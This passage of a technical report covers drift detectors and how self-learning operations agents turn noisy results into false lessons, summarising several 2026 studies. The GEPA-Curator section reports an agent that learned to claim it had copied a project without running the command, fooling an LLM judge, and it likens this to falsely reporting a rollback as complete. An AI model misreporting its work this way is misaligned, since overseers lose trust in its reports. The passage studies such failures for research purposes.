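Constant noise instead makes real changes harder to detect. With an accurate monitor, DDM takes about 190 incidents to detect a rise in the true failure rate from 10% to 20%. If the monitor has always flipped 10% of verdicts, the recorded failure rate rises only from 18% to 26%, and DDM takes about 460 incidents.

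The other two detectors respond differently to the same history of 500 incidents with a 10% failure rate. The table shows how many further incidents each formula needs on average, with *δ* = 0.002 for ADWIN and CapyMOA's slack and limit for Page-Hinkley, but without the fading of old evidence:

| What happens next | DDM | ADWIN | Page-Hinkley |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded failure rate rises to 18%. | 273 | No alarm expected | About 1,650 |
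| The recorded failure rate rises to 60%. | 28 | 30 | About 110 |
| Every result is a failure. | 15 | 9 | About 60 |

ADWIN avoids the false alarm in the first row because 500 old results are too few to establish a difference of eight points. It would miss a real change of the same size for the same reason. If an agent counts every alert in a storm, as in the last row, a single failed repair with 15 alerts would make DDM declare drift, and nine alerts would be enough for ADWIN.

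### How reliable the alarms are in tests

Researchers usually test detectors on streams in which they know when the change occurs. In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) compared detectors that monitor a model's errors with detectors that monitor only its input data. They used three artificial datasets, each generated ten times, and two real ones. They divided each stream into batches and checked which batches set off an alarm.

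On the artificial data with a sudden change, ADWIN detected every change in the first possible batch and raised no false alarms. DDM missed the change in all 30 streams. Most detectors that monitored the inputs either missed some changes or raised false alarms in 10–41% of the batches without drift. They did worst on categorical data, such as car type, which the researchers had converted into long rows of zeros and ones.

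When a gradual change took 10,000 examples or more to complete, the false-alarm rate of detectors that watched errors rose to as much as 100%. Detectors that watched inputs kept about the same false-alarm rate but took longer to find the change.

Results on real data were mixed. In the electricity data, ADWIN detected the week when a new market rule took effect, without a false alarm. DDM did the same with three of the five models, but with the other two it raised an alarm in every earlier week. Most other detectors also raised alarms in every earlier week. In the flight-delay data, the best result came from ADWIN with one model, which raised a false alarm on one of the two days before the change. The percentages for the real data are very rough because there were so few batches before the change. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues concluded that the detectors they tested are not fully reliable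 as alarms.

They also found that noise in 10% or 20% of the data did no noticeable harm. However, their data generator could not add noise to only part of a stream, so the noise was the same before and after the change. The experiment therefore didn't test a monitor that breaks partway through. They measured delay in whole batches, which can hide the kind of slowdown that constant noise causes in DDM.

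#### The 2026 comparison

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten detectors on 16 datasets. It argues that many earlier rankings are unreliable because the studies used different models and different rules for counting alarms. For example, some counted a second alarm about the same change as a false alarm, while others ignored it.

A detector's false-alarm rate can depend heavily on the model it monitors. On one artificial stream with gradual changes, DDM raised a false alarm about once every 238,000 examples when it monitored the errors of a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model. With a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, it raised one about every 1,400 examples. ADWIN's rate varied much less across three models, from one in 4,400 to one in 9,700. ADWIN detected 60–80% of the changes, while DDM detected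 20–60%. A team therefore can't assume that a published false-alarm rate will hold for its own agent.

To compare detectors more fairly, Iovine and colleagues fed them all the errors of the same simple classifier, in nine configurations. An alarm counts as correct if it comes within a fixed number of examples after a change, and further alarms in that period count neither for nor against the detector. The overall score is:

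score = share of changes found × share of alarms that are correct × (1 − average delay / longest allowed delay)

If a detector finds 80% of changes, half of its alarms are correct, and it takes a quarter of the allowed time, it scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.30. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes and was among the fastest, but it was among those that raised more false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. All ten detectors usually did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones.

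ADWIN raises false alarms in these benchmarks, despite being conservative in the worked example, partly because its threshold shrinks as the window grows. In a stream of many thousands of examples, it therefore flags small differences. Common software versions also use a less conservative formula than the one behind the guarantees. An agent with a few hundred incidents would probably miss more changes than these benchmarks suggest.

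A detector that raises fewer false alarms can also miss real changes. In *OPTWIN*, Tosi and Theobald criticise the high false-alarm rates of existing detectors and present a detector of the same name that saved up to 21% of retraining time in their tests. But when Iovine and colleagues compared detectors, OPTWIN missed so many changes that they had to leave it out of some of the statistics. They ran every detector with its default settings, so OPTWIN might have done better with other settings.

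#### Delayed results

Detectors that monitor errors have to wait for the true results, which can take weeks in operations. Narya's observation period, for example, is 10 to 30 days. If an agent handles ten incidents a day and gets reliable verdicts after two weeks, every alarm comes 140 incidents later. DDM would then need about 168 incidents instead of 28 to detect that the failure rate has risen to 60%.

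Delays can also distort the failure rate. Suppose a monitor confirms successes within minutes, but engineers take a week to confirm failures. The recorded failure rate is then too low until the engineers' verdicts arrive. If DDM processes results as they arrive, it stores this low rate as its minimum and may mistake the late failures for drift. To avoid this, an agent can hold back every result until the slowest kind of verdict has had time to arrive, then feed the results to the detector in the order the incidents occurred.

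### Detectors that need few or no labels

Verifying every result is expensive, so some researchers have tried to detect drift with fewer labels, meaning known true results. Such a detector can also be less dependent on the monitor. The table shows how three approaches would respond to different changes:

| What changes | Watching recorded results (DDM, ADWIN, Page-Hinkley) | Watching only inputs (McUDI) | Comparing with a model trained on fresh expert labels (CDSeer) |
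|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor starts to misreport results. | Possible false alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| The faults look the same, but restarts no longer cure them. | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Traffic doubles, and the same repairs still work. | No alarm | False alarm | Usually no alarm |

#### McUDI

In *McUDI*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce false alarms by ignoring unimportant inputs. Their detector keeps only the inputs that contribute more than average to a trained random forest's predictions. It then compares the training data with the new data using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. McUDI raises an alarm if a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

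The researchers tested it on daily batches of the Google job data and weekly batches from a year of the Backblaze disk data. They counted a batch as drift if the model made significantly more or fewer errors on it than on the previous batch.

| | Disks: all inputs | Disks: McUDI | Jobs: all inputs | Jobs: McUDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted batches that set off an alarm | 72% | 69% | 90% | 82% |
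| Stable batches that did not | 9% | 44% | 0% | 1% |

Leaving out unimportant inputs clearly helped with the disks, where the model relied mainly on 7 of 19 inputs, but for the jobs, McUDI raised an alarm in almost every stable batch. The average of the two percentages in each column is 57% for disks and 42% for jobs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The size of the datasets probably explains many of the false alarms. A week of disk data contains roughly 135,000 records, and with two samples of that size, the test detects a gap of only about half a percentage point. A difference that small is statistically significant but may not affect the model's predictions.

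Because McUDI raised so many alarms, it saved little work. Its alarms triggered retraining of the disk model in 23.4 of 25 weeks on average and of the job model on 12.5 of 14 days. Compared with retraining every time, this took 6.5% fewer labels for disks (a saving of 260,000) and 8.9% fewer for jobs (30,000). The disk model's AUC was 0.91 with McUDI, 0.91 with retraining every time and 0.90 with no retraining. For the job model, the figures were 0.86, 0.87 and 0.83. Skipping one retraining in fifteen at random would probably have worked about as well for the disks.

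#### CDSeer

Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, describe CDSeer, which the telecommunications company Ericsson uses internally. It asks experts to label a small, varied sample of the data and works in five steps:

1. CDSeer groups the latest 1,000 data points by similarity.
2. It selects one point from each group, and an expert labels it. The expert can skip a point or swap it for another from the same group.
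3. An algorithm gives the unlabelled points the labels of similar labelled ones.
4. A second model, the inspector, trains on these labels.
5. The Page-Hinkley test watches how often the inspector disagrees with the deployed model, and a clear rise sets off an alarm.

Pham and colleagues compared CDSeer with ECHO, an earlier method that also needs only some of the labels, and with a Page-Hinkley test that had all of them. The main experiment used a month of data from Ericsson's routers, during which equipment upgrades twice changed the causes of congestion. Google's job data had no known dates of change, so the researchers used the alarms of another Page-Hinkley test as approximate dates.

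| | Page-Hinkley with all labels | ECHO | CDSeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ericsson routers** | | | |
| Alarms that were correct | 100% | 14.3% | 71.4% |
| Changes found | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Data labelled | 100% | 48.1% | 0.6% |
| **Google jobs** | | | |
| Alarms that were correct | 69.2% | 1.3% | 17.6% |
| Changes found | 53.8% | 75.0% | 35.7% |
| Data labelled | 100% | 91.7% | 0.8% |

On the router data, the percentages correspond to about one false alarm in the month for CDSeer and 12 for ECHO. CDSeer made 80 label requests to the experts, compared with 22,459 for ECHO, which requests labels one by one. The Google results are much weaker, although the approximate standard makes them hard to interpret.

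The effect on the deployed models is also hard to judge. The router model's accuracy rose from 96.6% without a detector to 96.8% with CDSeer. But fewer than 4.1% of the examples were congestion, so a model that never predicted congestion would have been about 96% accurate. The gain was clearer on the electricity data, where accuracy rose from 66.1% to 77.3%.

For operations agents, the most useful part of CDSeer is that its labels come from an expert, who can investigate a few incidents and get the right answer even while the monitor is misreporting. If the team filled in the labels from the monitor's verdicts to save time, the inspector would learn the monitor's errors, and CDSeer could raise the same false alarm as DDM. Pham and colleagues did not measure this effect because their tests always used correct labels.

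### What to do after an alarm

Gama and colleagues originally responded to an alarm by discarding the old model and retraining, which is the most drastic response. It is appropriate after a real, lasting change. But if the monitor is at fault, retraining replaces what the agent learned from many good verdicts with what it learns from a few bad ones. An agent can choose a response that does less damage if the alarm turns out to be false.

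The quickest check is to ask an engineer to investigate a few recent failures. In the worked example, 18% of repairs are recorded as failures after the monitor breaks, and half of those repairs actually worked. An engineer who investigates five of them has a 97% chance of finding at least one that worked. If the system had really changed and the monitor were accurate, all five would be real failures. Many monitors record some false failures even in normal times, so the engineer should compare the share of false failures with the usual share. For example, with the monitor from the earlier arithmetic, 18% of recorded failures were false for a repair that works 80% of the time.

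A team can also test the monitor directly by pointing it at a test server known to be healthy, then at one an engineer has deliberately broken. If the monitor normally makes no mistakes and now flips 10% of its verdicts, 30 such tests have a 96% chance of revealing the defect. If it normally misreports 5% of cases and now misreports 15%, the team needs about 50 tests. Both are far fewer than the 273 incidents before DDM's alarm, so the team could run these tests on a schedule and might find the defect before any alarm.

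The known cases have to resemble the agent's real work. A monitor that reads a stored "healthy" reply after a restart would pass every test that doesn't include a restart, and a simple test server won't reveal gray failures. Passing the test makes a defect in the monitor less likely but doesn't prove that the system has changed.

A third option is to keep the old model while a new one trains. *Improving Adaptive Bagging Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Bifet, Holmes and colleagues) describes a system that runs several models in parallel and uses ADWIN to decide when to drop one that performs badly, so a false alarm removes at most one model.

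Running models in parallel also works when verdict errors are random. Suppose the old model truly fails in 10% of incidents and the hastily retrained one in 15%. With the broken monitor, their recorded failure rates are 18% and 22%, so the old model still has the better record. But confirming a difference this small takes about 1,560 incidents per model if the models handle different incidents. A team can compare predictors much faster because both can predict the same case, and engineers can likewise compare the repairs that two agents propose for one outage. But if the monitor's errors depend on the action, the parallel run may favour the worse model.

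An agent with written lessons can easily keep its old model. It can set the affected lessons aside and restore them if the engineer finds a fault in the monitor.

### The cost of a false alarm and of a missed change

Whether an agent should act on an alarm without checking it first depends on how often alarms are right and how many failed repairs each kind of error causes. Suppose that after a false alarm, the agent fails in 15% of incidents instead of 10% for the 300 incidents it takes to relearn its lessons. The false alarm then causes 15 extra failed repairs. Suppose also that after a real change, the old remedy fails 60% of the time, while a better one would fail 20% of the time. Missing the change for 100 incidents then causes 40 extra failed repairs.

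Let *q* be the share of alarms that are correct, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed change. For each real change that the detector finds, it raises (1 − *q*)/*q* false alarms on average. Automatic relearning is worthwhile if these cost less than missing the change:

*F* × (1 − *q*)/*q* < *M*, or *q* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

With *F* = 15 and *M* = 40, acting on alarms helps the agent only if more than 27% of them are correct. CDSeer would easily meet that threshold on the router data, where 71.4% of its alarms were correct. With the 17.6% it achieved on the Google data, there would be almost five false alarms for each correct one. These would cause about 70 failed repairs to avoid 40, so the agent would do better to ignore the detector.

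The harm from false alarms and missed changes depends on the fault. A false alarm is especially harmful for a rare fault, because the agent may need years to replace the lost records. If a repair can now delete data, missing that change does far more harm than relearning would. In their paper on McUDI, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues cite losses of $300,000 to $400,000 from service interruptions due to degraded models, without stating the period. They also point out that retraining involves more than computing, because a company may have to check that the new model complies with its rules and then integrate it with other software.

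A team can use a more sensitive detector if its engineers have time to check each alarm before the agent discards its lessons. Pham and colleagues report that Ericsson's engineers prefer a detector that misses few changes, even if it raises more false alarms, because they can quickly rule those out. If investigating five recorded failures keeps the agent from discarding its lessons, a false alarm leads to five investigations instead of 15 failed repairs.

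## How noise turns into lasting lessons

A false alarm about drift can make an agent discard lessons that are still correct. An agent can also keep a lesson that was never correct. Later results don't automatically dilute a written lesson, so one misleading incident can determine how the agent handles every similar incident afterward.

### From one incident to a standing rule

Recall the useless restart of the shop's payment service, which seemed to work because customers were going to bed. The mistake can outlive the incident in five steps:

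1. The agent interprets the result. It sees a restart followed by a recovery and concludes that the restart worked.
2. It generalises. The lesson reads, "When checkout times out, restart the payment service," and leaves out the time of day, which would have pointed to the real reason.
3. It stores the lesson without the telemetry, so a later session can't check the conclusion.
4. It retrieves the lesson weeks later, when checkout times out for a different reason, because the two incidents look alike.
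5. It acts on the lesson and produces new evidence. If this fault also happens to clear by itself, the lesson now has two successes behind it.

The last step can keep a useless lesson alive for a long time. Suppose the agent drops a lesson after two failures in a row. A useless restart fails only in the share *q* of incidents that don't clear by themselves. If incidents are independent, the agent keeps the lesson on average for:

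number of incidents = (1 + *q*) / *q*²

If 60% of faults clear on their own, *q* is 0.4 and the agent keeps the lesson for about nine incidents. If 80% clear on their own, it keeps the lesson for 30 incidents, or two and a half years if the fault occurs monthly. During that time the agent never starts by looking for a configuration change, so it collects no evidence that another approach works better.

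### RSE-Bench: learning from noisy experience

RSE-Bench, released in October 2026, measures how much ordinary noise harms agents that write lessons. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) took RSE-Bench's tasks from six existing benchmarks. The agents edit spreadsheets, answer questions about scanned documents, do household tasks in a text simulation, and work through series of related tasks in fields such as finance and law.

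For each benchmark, an agent goes through 50 training tasks three times and revises its lessons along the way. The software then picks the version of the lessons that did best on 30 other tasks, freezes it, and tests the agent on 50 or 80 new tasks. The main test contains no noise, so any loss must come from what the agent learned.

The researchers compared three methods for writing lessons. ACE adds rules to a playbook and accepts every addition. SkillOpt edits a document and normally keeps an edit only if the agent then does better on the 30 selection tasks. RethinkSkill rewrites its whole document after each pass, based on a list of successes and failures, and applies a similar test. Each method ran three times with each of two models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

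Yu, Luo and colleagues injected noise at four points, one at a time, without changing the goal of the task, the correct answer or the scoring. The scores below are averages over all methods, models and benchmarks:

| Learning condition | What the researchers changed | Average test score | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | | 66.3% | |
| Clean learning | Nothing | 71.1% | 100% |
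| Noisy instructions | Added irrelevant details or side issues to the request | 68.3% | 42.1% |
| Mismatched outcomes | Paired the record of one attempt with the result of another | 68.0% | 35.5% |
| Damaged records | Deleted about a quarter of the agent's text and tool output from the record, without marking the gaps | 68.0% | 34.4% |
| Noisy evidence | Added similar but irrelevant files or pages, or repeated old observations | 67.5% | 25.5% |

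Clean learning added 4.8 points to the score, and noise took away between 2.8 and 3.6 of them, leaving 25.5% to 42.1% of the gain. The proportional loss looks large partly because the gain was small. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, since noise lowered the score in 23 of the 24 combinations of method, model and noise. In five combinations the agent did worse than it had with no lessons at all, although in two of these the difference was less than 0.2 points. The ranking of the four kinds of noise is uncertain because their averages differ by less than one point, while the spreadsheet scores of one combination had a standard deviation of about three points between runs.

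Damaged records and mismatched outcomes did about as much harm as noise in the tasks themselves. They changed only what the agent read afterwards, not how it worked or how well it did. In operations, the equivalents would be lost log lines and a late alert that marks the wrong repair as failed.

Mismatches could do harm even when they were infrequent. On the spreadsheet tasks, 21% of ACE's training attempts and 15% of RethinkSkill's were paired with another attempt's result. With DeepSeek, ACE's score fell from 90.0% to 80.0%, while RethinkSkill's rose from 88.3% to 89.2%, so the effect depends heavily on the method.

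How much noise lowers scores also depends on the task. Compared with clean learning, noise lowered scores by an average of 10.9% on SkillFlow, a collection of multi-step workflows, but by only 1.4% on questions about a single page. Diagnosing and repairing an outage is more like a multi-step workflow.

#### Training under the expected noise

If an agent will face noise later, it might seem sensible to train it under the same noise. Yu, Luo and colleagues tested this with ACE and DeepSeek on the spreadsheet tasks:

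| Lessons from | Clean test | Test with noisy instructions | Test with noisy evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.6% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| Clean training | 90.0% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Training with noisy instructions | 74.6% | 71.3% | |
| Training with noisy evidence | 74.2% | | 70.0% |

In both noisy tests, the agent did worst after training under the matching noise. Even lessons from clean training made it do worse than having no lessons. In one example, the agent's lessons assumed a certain workbook layout, and an added file broke that assumption. The agent gave a wrong answer after 13 steps, whereas it had needed 21 steps without the extra file.

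Increasing training from one pass to three widened the gap between clean and noisy training. In a single run of each kind, the score on clean tests rose from 85.0% to 90.0% when the passes were clean, but fell from 76.3% to 73.8% when they contained noise. An agent that keeps learning from the same noisy source may therefore get steadily worse.

A stronger model reduced the damage. With GPT-5.5, ACE scored 95.0% on the spreadsheet tasks after clean learning. All four kinds of noise still lowered that score, but the most harmful kind lowered it by 6.3 points, compared with 15.8 points with DeepSeek. These follow-up tests cover one method and one type of task, so they show that training under noise can fail but not that it always does.

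### How a wrong explanation becomes a rule

In one run with ACE, the feedback was wrong for 32 attempts, 16 of which were successes reported as failures. The model usually accepted these false failures and explained them. When the agent solved one spreadsheet task but was told it had failed, the model invented a reason for the failure and used it to justify two new rules.

The software discarded all the rules from that run when it chose which version to keep. In a run on other tasks, false failures did contribute to lessons that went into use. Six of the 50 results in one training pass were mismatched, and the 11 rules from that pass became the final playbook. The agent cited its most-used rule in all 50 test tasks. Yu, Luo and colleagues could not trace any rule to a particular mismatch because the model had justified its rules by the general pattern of failures.

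When parts of its records were deleted, the model blamed the records. On spreadsheet tasks, 63% of its reflections after the deletions mentioned garbled or truncated output, compared with 7% after clean runs. The researchers counted these by keyword, so the figures are approximate. The model sometimes then wrote rules about distrusting logs and tools, which didn't help it solve later tasks. An operations agent that loses part of its logs could similarly write a lesson about unreliable logging and learn nothing about the fault.

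Other rules were reasonable during training but omitted the condition that made them reasonable. One agent learned to leave alone any worksheet that the task didn't name while extra worksheets cluttered the files. In a clean file, it calculated the correct value but left it in a side column because it treated the place where the value belonged as off limits. Another agent had learned to inspect every worksheet before changing anything. When the request contained irrelevant details, it kept checking until it reached its 40-step limit without submitting an answer. It had solved the same task without those details in 13 steps.

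#### Misreading real failures

Agents also draw wrong lessons from failures that really happened. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, had agents learn only from failed runs, without telling them that the runs had failed or why. For each model, they chose tasks that it had failed three times, and they excluded errors in the infrastructure and the scoring. Three annotators then compared a sample of the agents' new lessons with the runs behind them. The table gives the range across models, methods and types of task, and one lesson could contain several errors:

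| Error | Share of updates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a harmful step as good practice | 20–44% | An agent wasted 20 steps on drawers, found the statue it needed on a shelf, left it there and ran out of steps. The lesson praised the thorough search. |
| Names the wrong cause | 25–53% | An agent on the wrong page of a shop took the page's filters as proof that it had found the right category. |
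| Drops a condition or overstates certainty | 20–35% | A rule about going back before a new search became a rule about always going back. |
| Gives harmful advice | 23–43% | A lesson recommended handing a case to someone else after three failed explanations, although possible repairs remained. |

GPT-5.6 Sol made most of these errors less often than the smaller Qwen3.5-27B. The error rates are probably higher than they would be with a good monitor, because these agents had to work out for themselves whether they had succeeded. But the tests show that an agent can have an accurate record of a failure and still explain it wrongly, so repairing a faulty monitor removes only one source of false lessons.

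Correct lessons were also of limited use. In five setups, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues deleted every lesson that they could not verify by hand. The agents then did slightly better when retrying tasks they had failed. But on new tasks, agents in four of the five setups did no better than agents without lessons, because the lessons were too specific to the original tasks.

Agents improved more on new tasks when they learned from successful runs than when they learned from official feedback about their failures. Spurious successes are therefore a particular concern in operations, because a recorded success looks like the most useful material for a lesson.

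### Lessons from chance failures

Even a correct record of a correct verdict can mislead, because a good choice sometimes fails by chance. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether language models turn such failures into lessons that lead to worse choices. The experiment used 256 synthetic worlds, each with a recurring task, such as exporting data or rebuilding a search index, that an agent can do with either of two tools. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%.

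The main test had four steps:

1. In a scripted run, an agent chooses the better tool, which fails with a temporary error.
2. A model writes a lesson from this run. It follows the instruction for failed runs from ReasoningBank, a published system for agent memory.
3. A new session of the same model receives the log, the result of the last run and the lesson.
4. The model names the tool it would use first in the next run.

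For comparison, other sessions received an irrelevant note or a lesson from a successful run instead of the failure lesson. Nakayashiki published the design and planned analysis before the experiment, which produced 90,084 answers from 11 models.

The failure contained almost no information about which tool was better. In a sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of its 240 runs and the worse tool in 145 of its 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the worse tool's 60.4%.

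With the lesson from that failure in memory, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs, compared with 0.4% with either an irrelevant note or a lesson from a success. In all of these runs, the models knew that the better tool had just failed, so the failure alone does not explain the difference. The lesson alone doesn't either, because the models chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of runs when they read the same lesson after a reported success. Nakayashiki did not test a note that repeated the report of the failure without advice, so part of the effect could come from reading about the failure twice.

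The lessons often contained sensible advice for a different situation. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. In the next run, the model cited this lesson as its reason for starting with the worse tool, although nothing had failed yet in that run. Claude Opus 5.5 drew a better conclusion from a similar failure in another world: "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)."

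#### Differences between models

The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one. The two middle columns of percentages are for lessons written with revised instructions:

| Model | Original instruction | Added note on judging decisions | One instruction for all results | Irrelevant note instead of a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
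| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

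Three models never chose the worse tool in these tests, but Qwen chose it in more than a third of runs. A team therefore can't assume that a memory system that works with one model will be safe with another. Because each model wrote its own lessons, the comparison doesn't show whether the weaker results came from worse lessons or less careful reading.

A model's resistance to bad orders was also a poor guide to whether it would resist bad lessons. Kimi and Grok almost never obeyed a stored note that simply told them to use the worse tool, but they did follow lessons that gave reasons for using it.

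#### Stating that failures are independent

In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson raised the share of worse choices by about 4 percentage points in those worlds and by 18 points in the worlds without the statement. The two halves contained different worlds, so the comparison doesn't prove that adding the statement would reduce the effect.

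Without the statement, the worse choice is sometimes reasonable. A tool that has just failed might still be broken, so an agent could sensibly avoid it for a while. Operations agents are usually in this situation, because failures during an outage often share a cause. The lesson to avoid the tool does lasting harm if the agent keeps following it after the problem has passed.

#### Lucky successes

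Nakayashiki also tested the reverse case, in which the worse tool succeeds by luck. On average, lessons from these successes had no detectable effect. The models chose the worse tool in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% of runs with an irrelevant note. After adjusting for how the choice changes without a lesson, the 95% interval for the effect is −0.1 to +0.5 percentage points. DeepSeek may be an exception, since it chose the worse tool 8 times in 256 worlds with the lesson and never with the note.

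One possible reason is that ReasoningBank's instruction for failed runs requires the model to explain why the run failed and how to prevent the failure, even if the decision was sound. After a lucky success, by contrast, the log contains evidence against any advice to keep using the worse tool. Operations agents rarely have hundreds of reliable results for each repair, so lucky successes could mislead them more than they misled the models in this experiment.

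#### Two rewritten instructions

The first revision added three sentences to ReasoningBank's instruction. They told the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, not to treat one result as proof, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. This lowered the average share of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%.

The second revision used a single instruction for successes and failures, and let the model write that nothing needed to change. The average share fell to 3.1%. Because the revision made both changes at once, it's unclear which of them helped.

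Neither revision worked for every model. Of the six models that the original lessons clearly misled, the added sentences clearly helped three and the single instruction helped five. Nothing clearly helped Mistral. Nakayashiki tested both revisions only with failures due to chance. If a tool really breaks, a model that often concludes "no change needed" might be slower to stop using it.

### False beliefs that stay in memory

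Researchers can test whether a stored lesson causes an agent's behaviour by deleting the lesson and repeating the task. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is this machine playing?* with a belief that an agent had formed by itself. They gave the coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, control of a body on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring. Thirteen such agents spent 30 hours there without an assigned task. Every hour, the software reset the island and started a new session, so only the agents' text files carried over.

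Afterwards, the agents had an hour for each of four building and throwing tasks. They generally did better than newcomers with empty memories. But when asked to build the tallest possible tower, two of them managed only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer.

Agent 7, one of the weakest builders, had wrongly written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of the belief and ran the edited and unedited versions of the agent five times each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers, while its results on the other three tasks did not change significantly.

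Erasing correct knowledge usually made the agents perform worse. When Agent 2 lost its notes on how to make extra blocks with the rock, it built an average of two five-block towers, down from six. But a correct lesson could get in the way. Agent 1 had learned to throw blocks while jumping, which helped it hit a high platform quickly. Without that lesson, it got more objects onto the platform, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them.

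False beliefs can survive because they keep the agent from collecting evidence against them. Another agent recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed and corrected this only after it happened to try placing it from a higher position. The agents rarely deleted anything from their memories. The test of Agent 7 covers one agent and one belief in an artificial world, and the researchers added no noise, so it shows the harm of a false belief but not how noise creates one.

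A lesson is harder to delete when it mixes useful and harmful advice. In RSE-Bench, an agent cited one such lesson in 75 of 80 spreadsheet tasks and solved 56 of them. Part of the lesson was sound advice to be careful, and part came from the noise. ACE has no way to remove only the bad part, so a team would have to delete the whole lesson or rewrite it by hand.

### Flaky tasks and rules that please the judge

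Lessons can also get worse when the judge is inconsistent. GEPA, a method for improving an agent's prompt, has a language model examine failed runs and propose changes. In *GEPA-Curator*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how GEPA performs on tasks that offer little to learn from, using a copy of GitLab, a website for software projects. They sorted some of the tasks into four groups. Easy tasks already worked, learnable tasks could improve with a better prompt, and impossible tasks always failed. Flaky tasks succeeded about half the time whatever the prompt, often because another language model, acting as judge, gave different verdicts on similar results.

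GEPA scored nearly perfectly when learnable tasks were mixed with easy ones, but no higher than 12 of 16 when they were mixed with flaky or impossible ones. The groups were small and GEPA had trained on the same tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

In one case, flaky verdicts led GEPA to add an instruction that the agent should perform "a plausible generic action" instead of asking for clarification when a task didn't name its target. When asked to copy a software project, the agent then looked up the copy command and claimed to have copied the project without running the command. The judge accepted this because the agent had no terminal in which to run it. The success rate on flaky tasks rose, but only because the agent had become better at satisfying the judge. An apparently random error had become systematic. An operations agent could similarly learn to report a rollback as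 complete after merely finding the right command.

Impossible tasks produced a different harmful rule. After two failures on vaguely worded tasks, GEPA added an instruction to search every group, project and folder. With this rule, an agent that had previously found a certain guide in five actions used all 30 permitted actions without reaching it. GEPA kept the rule because the batch's total score had risen from 8 to 9.

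Yu, Lee and colleagues built GEPA-Curator to choose better training material. A language model reads the history of each task, skips those that seem flaky or impossible for now, and shows GEPA an earlier success when a task fails. When Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed the changes, the average success rate on new tasks from four websites was 78.7% with ordinary GEPA and 82.1% with GEPA-Curator. When Claude Opus 5 proposed them, the rates were 79.5% and 84.5%.

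A simpler rule, which skipped tasks after three successes or three failures in a row, couldn't recognise flaky tasks because their mixed results look like those of difficult but learnable tasks. On GitLab, the rule reached 81.8%, compared with 84.2% when the language model chose the tasks, but a difference this small could be due to chance. On AppWorld, a benchmark with more consistent scoring, the rule did slightly better than the language model. Reading the history in detail is therefore probably most useful when verdicts are unreliable.

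### From test tasks to live outages

These five studies show that language-model agents can turn misleading results into harmful lessons. They can't show how often this happens in operations, because the researchers chose the tasks and, in the noise experiments, the kind and amount of noise. None of the studies involved a live outage or documents an operations agent in production that learned a false lesson from noise and then acted on it.

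The harm could be greater during outages than in these studies. In RSE-Bench, the correct evidence was always available, and Nakayashiki's models had a reliable log to check each lesson against. An operations agent may have neither. GEPA-Curator identifies flaky tasks by running them repeatedly, but a team can't rerun an outage. The harm could also be smaller, because engineers approve some repairs and correct some investigations, and the strongest models were less easily misled.

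The experiments also provide little evidence about the fifth step, in which the agent's actions confirm its own lesson. Nakayashiki's models only named a tool, and nothing happened as a result. In RSE-Bench, agents did use their lessons during later training passes, but the researchers did not separate the effect of those lessons from the effect of additional noise. The best production evidence comes from systems at Azure that don't write lessons. CoreSec treated other teams' copies of its own diagnoses as new evidence, and failure predictors became less accurate after retraining on their own alarms.

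To document the whole process in production, a team would have to store each lesson with the incident it came from and record every later use. Engineers would then need to find the true cause of the original incident, and of enough later ones to tell whether the lesson had helped or the faults had ended on their own.

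## Deciding which outcomes may change the agent

An agent doesn't have to learn from every incident. A team can leave unreliable episodes out of the agent's records, test lessons before the agent keeps them, and limit the damage from lessons that turn out to be wrong. These safeguards address different errors. For example, leaving out incidents with missing telemetry doesn't stop the agent from drawing too broad a rule from a correct verdict, and testing new lessons doesn't catch those that later go out of date.

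### Leaving out spoiled episodes

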